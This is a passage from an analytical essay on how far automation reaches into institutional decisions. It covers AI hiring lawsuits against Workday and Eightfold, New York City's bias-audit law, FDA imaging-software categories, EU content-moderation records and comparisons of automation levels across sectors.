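Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes class status for potentially millions of applicants, and the other asks the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features separately, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

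Almost everyone who applies for a job gets rejection or silence, which weakens one of Workday's arguments. Workday points out that applicants describe these same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. In the invented vacancy, 999 of 1,000 people would report rejection or silence whether software or a recruiter had read their CVs. It would be more useful to compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on and off. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age, so their expert couldn't make that comparison.

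Workday's point about configuration is stronger, because a match score, like the credit score sold to two banks, can decide the outcome at one employer and have little effect at another. The plaintiffs will need evidence of how employers used the score.

### The suit against Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a suit in 2026 that avoids the question of who made the hiring decision. They are suing Eightfold, whose software rates applicants' likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold builds these ratings partly from sources outside the application, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person looks at them.

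The plaintiffs argue that the ratings are consumer reports, like credit reports, under a 1970 federal law. Such a report only has to serve, or be expected to serve, as a factor in someone's eligibility for a job, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. If the argument succeeds, it will mean that the law required Eightfold to make certain disclosures and give applicants a way to see and correct their reports. The National Law Review notes that the plaintiffs don't need to prove bias. The law provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one such violation for each of 100,000 applicants would mean damages of $10 million to $100 million.

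Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. The case has moved to a federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the 1970 law does not cover software that analyses information for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs had relied partly on 2024 federal guidance that applied the law to algorithmic hiring scores, but Built In reports that the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal makes their case harder but doesn't decide it, because the text of the law hasn't changed.

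### A law that depends on the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to get an independent bias audit of it, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares pass rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail. An audit of the CV score in the example would report the 0.85 but not the 0.61.

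The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules, in force since July 2023, narrow that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer combines a tool's score with ratings from a recruiter and a manager. If the score counts for 40 percent and the ratings for 30 percent each, the law covers the tool. If the score counts for 30 percent and the ratings for 35 percent each, the law doesn't cover the tool, although the score could still decide who gets the job. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, objected to a draft of this rule for that reason. It called the narrower definition a loophole and pointed out that employers wouldn't have to reveal the weights.

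A single weight also describes a score's role poorly when the pipeline has several steps. In the invented vacancy, the CV score might count for only 10 percent in the final choice among eight people, but the employer relied on nothing else to screen out 680 applicants. The law should therefore cover the score, though an outsider who knew only the 10 percent figure would conclude that it doesn't.

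As a result, nobody can calculate how many employers comply with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell from the other employers' websites whether they broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool didn't influence hiring decisions enough for the law to apply.

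The city has struggled too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Better inspections will help with missing notices, but an inspector still needs the employer's records to find out how much a score counted in a hiring decision.

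### The completed profile

The levels below are typical of a large employer with many applicants per job. A small firm may automate nothing after the advert.

| Step | Stage | Usual level in 2026 | What the recruiter sees | Who disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert targeting and sourcing | Information acquisition | Mostly automated | Clicks, applications and suggested candidates | People who never see the advert |
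| Application intake | Decision selection | Full | Applicants who passed | People who answer "no", rightly or by mistake |
| CV parsing | Information acquisition | Full | A tidy profile | Nobody, but facts can go missing |
| Scoring and ranking | Information analysis, then decision selection at the cut-off | Full for scoring, often full for the cut-off | The top of a ranked list | Low scorers |
| Tests and AI interviews | Acquisition and analysis, then decision selection at the cut-off | Full or partial | Scores, sometimes transcripts | Low scorers and people who don't finish |
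| Shortlist | Decision selection | Level 3, since software has narrowed the options | Profiles with scores attached | Candidates the recruiter passes over |
| Interview and offer | Decision selection | Level 1 or 2 | The candidate | The other finalists |
| Rejection notice | Action implementation | Full | Usually nothing | Nobody new |

Human review would probably change the most outcomes around the CV cut-off. The applicants ranked 190th and 210th have nearly the same score, so a modest scoring error is enough to change which of them takes the test. The recruiter could read the CVs ranked 151 to 250, without their scores, and choose which 50 go forward. At three minutes each, this would take five hours, and it would have to happen before the test invitations go out.

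A recruiter who reads only the CVs near the cut-off won't find the applicant whom a parsing error ranked 800th. To catch such errors, the recruiter should also take a random sample of low scorers and compare their original CVs with the parsed profiles. Mistaken answers to the kill questions are easier to catch, because the form can ask anyone who answers "no" to confirm it.

The recruiter should also read the final 40 applications and record a provisional choice before seeing any scores, because Wilson's participants chose evenly when they had no AI to follow.

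Adding a human reviewer at the rejection notice would achieve the least, because the company has already filled the job by then. A reviewer who discovers that the 210th applicant was the best of the 1,000 can only invite them to apply again.

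## How stage profiles differ between sectors

Software can reject most of a large employer's applicants before a recruiter reads any applications, while American radiologists still read every scan, whether or not software has flagged it. To compare such sectors, an analyst chooses one decision in each, assigns a level of automation to every stage, and compares the resulting profiles stage by stage. One profile is more automated than another if it is higher at one or more stages and lower at none.

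*Algorithms in the court*, a survey on automation in judges' work, uses five levels, from manual to full. In the acquisition stage, at the lowest automated level, a computer gathers and displays information and offers filtering. At the full level, it filters and prioritises information without displaying any. For whole sectors, "none", "partial" and "full" are about as precise as the evidence allows.

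### Why the levels don't add up

These levels are ordered, but the distance between them isn't fixed. A fraud unit's software might collect records and compute a risk score, then leave an officer to make the decision and write the letter. A permit office's software might find some of the documents, check some of the figures, suggest an answer and draft part of the letter.

| | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
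|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud unit | Full | Full | None | None |
| Permit office | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The fraud unit has higher levels of automation at the first two stages and lower levels at the last two, so the two profiles cross. Assigning points to each level and adding them up would give each profile a single score, but which profile scores higher depends on the points chosen.

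| Points for none, partial and full | Fraud unit | Permit office |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 6 | 8 |

All three scoring schemes preserve the order of the levels, and we have no reason to prefer one of them for these two offices. The question of which office is more automated overall therefore has no answer, although we can still say which one automates more of any given stage. The meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect ranked systems from less to more automated, but none of its 18 experiments compared systems with crossed profiles.

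### Typical profiles in seven sectors

The levels below are judgements about what large institutions typically do in 2026. Each row covers a decision that goes against someone or leads to further action, because many institutions automate approvals and refusals differently.

| Sector | Decision | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision selection | Implementation | Cases nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
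| Medical imaging (US) | Order more tests or treatment | Partial | Partial | None | None | Usually none |
| Pretrial justice (US) | Set bail or detain | Partial | Full | Partial | None | None |
| Health insurance (US) | Refuse to pay for care | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Claims that software approves |
| Welfare fraud control | Refuse a payment | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Unflagged claims |
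| Consumer credit | Refuse a loan | Full | Full | Full | Full | Most clear cases |
| Hiring | Reject before interview | Full | Full | Full | Full | Low scorers |
| Content moderation | Remove a post | Full | Full | Full | Full | Unflagged posts and many removed ones |

In pretrial justice, a tool may recommend an outcome, but a judge sets the conditions of release. American health insurers generally need a clinician's signature for a medical denial, though the clinician may sign denials in batches. Welfare agencies like DWP pay unflagged claims automatically and have staff handle the rest, although Michigan's MiDAS also automated fraud accusations. Lenders can refuse everyone below a cut-off score, and for this reason a credit score came to count as a decision under European law. In hiring, a recruiter usually chooses among the candidates left after software screening.

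No sector here is more automated than another at one stage and less automated at a different stage, so we can order the sectors from medical imaging at the bottom to credit, hiring and content moderation at the top. The order applies only to the decisions compared here. For example, a bank may approve small loans automatically but have an underwriter examine every mortgage.

### Medical imaging software

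The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides imaging software into categories according to what it gives the clinician.

| Category | What the clinician gets | Main stage, for the decision about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A notice that an image may be urgent | Information acquisition |
| Detection | Marks on parts of the image that may be abnormal | Information acquisition, with some analysis |
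| Diagnosis | A description or score for a suspicious area | Information analysis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both marks and a description or score | Information acquisition and analysis |

FDA's *Product Classification* limits the image analysis results that triage software gives clinicians to triage and notification. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, the software doesn't point to a location in the image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Standard care remains the default for every patient. For diagnosis software, the federal regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician.

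The difference between detection and diagnosis matters when a radiologist overlooks something. Diagnosis software scores only areas the radiologist has already picked out, so it can't catch what they missed. Detection software can catch it, but a radiologist who relies on its marks may look less carefully at the rest of the image. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some of this software from review before sale. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that the agency held that the two kinds of software need different tests and that developers can't treat them as interchangeable.

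Researchers have also classified devices by how the work is split between the software and the clinician. An assistive device gives information or a decision that the clinician must confirm. A device with autonomous information supplies information, such as a heart measurement, that clinicians can use without confirming it. A device with autonomous decisions makes the decision it was built for, such as which scans to flag. The first such classification, from 2021, covered 49 machine-learning devices, and *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) extended it to 104 later ones.

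| | Approved by February 2020 | Approved May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 49 | 104 |
| Support diagnosis | 71% | 78% |
| Assistive | 47% | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 29% | 21% |

The fall in autonomous decisions is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the autonomous decisions in the first group were triage notifications, so even these devices usually left the diagnosis to a clinician. One exception screens people with diabetes for eye disease in primary care, and they are referred to a specialist based on its result. The labels come from approval documents, which describe how manufacturers intend clinicians to use a device, so actual use may differ. For example, an assistive device would be autonomous in practice if a radiologist confirmed every finding without looking at the image.

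The 2021 classification also sorted devices by stage and put 29 of the 49 at decision selection, which seems to contradict the "none" for medical imaging in the table of sectors. The researchers counted a triage alert as decision selection because it determines which scan to flag. The table is about what to do for the patient, and for that decision the alert is acquisition. They also counted marks on a mammogram as decision selection, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues would call them highlighting. Even the two people who classified the devices agreed much less on stage (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on autonomy (0.97).

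Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled medical devices up to June 2026, 76 percent of them in radiology. The FDA authorised 335 in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. About 60 percent of all the authorisations date from 2023 or later, so the autonomy figures above mostly describe older devices.

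Triage's share of these devices depends on which devices are counted. The main triage code accounts for 86 of the 1,614 authorisations, or 5 percent. But triage made up 59 percent of the products the FDA cleared between 2016 and October 2023 for flagging, detecting or diagnosing disease in images. The full list is much broader, and a quarter of it is imaging equipment with built-in AI, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. It also counts each new clearance of the same product separately, so Aidoc, which makes triage software, has 35 entries for six product names. None of these figures measure how often hospitals use the devices.

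"Triage" software can automate different stages in Europe and the United States. In September 2026 the German company Vara received certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. For the mammograms it clears, the software performs all four stages. American triage software may only change which image a radiologist reads first, so a table that compared "triage tools" by name would group two different stage profiles together.

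### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, the statement must include the facts behind the restriction, the rule the user broke, whether the platform used automated means, and how to seek redress. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. The duty first applied to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, then to smaller ones from February 2024.

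Each record has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The detection field covers acquisition and usually some analysis, while the decision field covers decision selection. Separate fields are useful because automation in detection and decision can vary independently. Software may find a post that a moderator then decides to remove, or a user may report a post that software then removes without a moderator.

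Social media platforms publish more about individual cases than any other sector in the table, but the accuracy of their records in the DSA Transparency Database depends on what the platforms report. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that platforms reported detecting and deciding most cases automatically, while X reported using no automation at all. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with X's records the worst. These results are from the database's first months, so they don't show how the platforms moderate posts today.

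The database's design is part of the problem. *Automated Transparency* (2024) concluded that compliance was problematic and that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. For example, a platform could describe a decision as "partially automated" whether the moderator studied the post with help from a translation tool or clicked "agree" on a recommendation to remove it.

A platform's overall share of automated decisions can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of content the platform removes. Suppose two platforms remove all spam automatically and have moderators decide everything else. One removes 900,000 spam comments and 100,000 other posts, so 90 percent of its decisions are fully automated. The other removes 100,000 of each, so its share is 50 percent, even though both treat any given post the same way. Comparing platforms within one category, such as hate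 speech, avoids this problem if they apply the category in the same way. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories to platforms' own terms and conditions, which could make such comparisons more reliable.

A bigger limitation is that platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. Suppose software on each of two platforms flags 1,000 posts for moderators, who remove 990 on the first platform and 400 on the second. The database will contain 990 records from the first and 400 from the second, all marked as detected by software and decided by a person. Nobody can calculate an override rate from these records, because they leave out the posts that moderators cleared. They also leave out harmful posts that the software missed.

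According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, the Act also requires platforms to publish transparency reports, which cover the error rates of their automated moderation. An error rate for removed posts would still leave out the posts that the system should have removed but missed. Estimating how many it missed requires a random sample of the posts left up, as with unflagged benefit claims.

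### Why the profiles differ

Case volume alone can't explain why some sectors automate more than others. Content moderation is far more automated than pretrial justice, and it also handles far more cases. A large platform may remove millions of posts in a month, while a judge can hear each defendant in turn. But breast screening also has a high volume, and European programmes still have two people read every mammogram. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* cites Vara's figure that about 97 percent of mammograms turn out to be normal. Screening 1,000 women therefore takes 2,000 readings, about 1,940 of which are of normal images. The programmes tolerate this because missing a cancer is so serious.

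Time pressure explains some of the difference between content moderation and health insurance, since a harmful post can spread in minutes but a bill for completed treatment can wait. It doesn't explain why employers often use software to reject applicants, since an employer that takes six weeks to fill a job could spend a few days reading CVs. Minutes also matter in stroke care, but American hospitals use software to change the order in which clinicians read scans and leave the diagnosis to the clinicians. Urgency can therefore lead an institution to automate an early stage without automating the choice.

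Automation should also be more attractive when gathering new evidence is expensive. A lender gets a credit report almost instantly, but interviewing an applicant for a small loan might cost more than the loan would earn. A judge can simply ask the defendant or a lawyer a question. This is consistent with credit being more automated than pretrial justice, but mammography is again an exception. As the FDA pointed out when it refused the petition, confirming a suspected cancer often takes a costly and unpleasant biopsy, yet radiologists still decide whom to call back.

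Lenders also learn whether their borrowers repay, so they can check scores against results, at least for the people they accepted. Radiologists have a harder time checking software, because they often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. Formal trials rarely provide that check. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported in August that only 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had registered prospective trials. If institutions automated only what they could check, though, employers would be among the most cautious, since they almost never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

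Who bears the consequences of mistakes seems more important. An employer that rejects a good applicant usually hires someone else and loses little, while a hospital that misses a cancer may have to pay damages. Accordingly, hiring is much more automated than medical imaging. But DWP automates approvals, where errors cost the department money, and has staff make refusals, where errors hurt claimants. An institution that automated only the decisions whose errors harm other people would do the opposite. DWP's choice makes sense if most requests are genuine, because automatic approval then saves the most work and spares most claimants a wait.

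The law is the best-supported explanation for why stage profiles differ between sectors. It fits pretrial justice, where a judge has to make the decision, and hiring, where employers are largely free to let software reject people. Breast screening provides a better comparison because the task is the same in the United States and Europe. The American triage category doesn't allow software to remove an image from the radiologist's queue. Vara's software now has a European certificate that allows it to do so, though screening programmes don't have to use it.

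Health insurance fits less well because laws requiring a doctor's review kept decision selection formally "partial" but didn't stop Cigna from denying claims in batches.

Seven sectors are too few to separate these six explanations. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table contains at most seven of them. The explanations also overlap, since legislators may require a human decision because a mistake would be so serious. Variation within one sector is more informative. If European screening programmes adopt software like Vara's while American ones don't, the volume of mammograms and the cost of a biopsy can't easily explain the difference.

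### When identical profiles have different effects

Health insurance and welfare fraud control have the same profile in the table of sectors, but Cigna's doctors reportedly didn't open patients' files, while DWP's reviewers don't see the risk rating and have to rely on other evidence.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a score gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being wrongful, and a reviewer should refuse any claim whose chance is above 50 percent. A reviewer who has only the score should refuse this one. Another reviewer opens the file and finds a document that is ten times as likely to appear in a rightful claim as in a wrongful one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is wrongful become

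$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 0.23$$

which is a probability of about 19 percent, so the second reviewer should pay. Both reviewers have the same authority and the same skill, and both apply the same threshold. The first can't improve on the score by thinking harder about it.

The document helps only if it adds something the score doesn't already reflect. If the software had already used the document to produce the 70 percent, the second reviewer would be counting it twice. A long file can therefore contain less independent evidence than a short phone call. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores partly because they had heard the calls themselves.

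The evidence reviewers have also varies within a sector. UnitedHealth says its physicians assess each patient individually, which, if true, puts them in a much better position than the Cigna doctors. An insurer that started giving doctors the patient's file and enough time to read it could therefore prevent many wrongful denials without changing any level in its profile.
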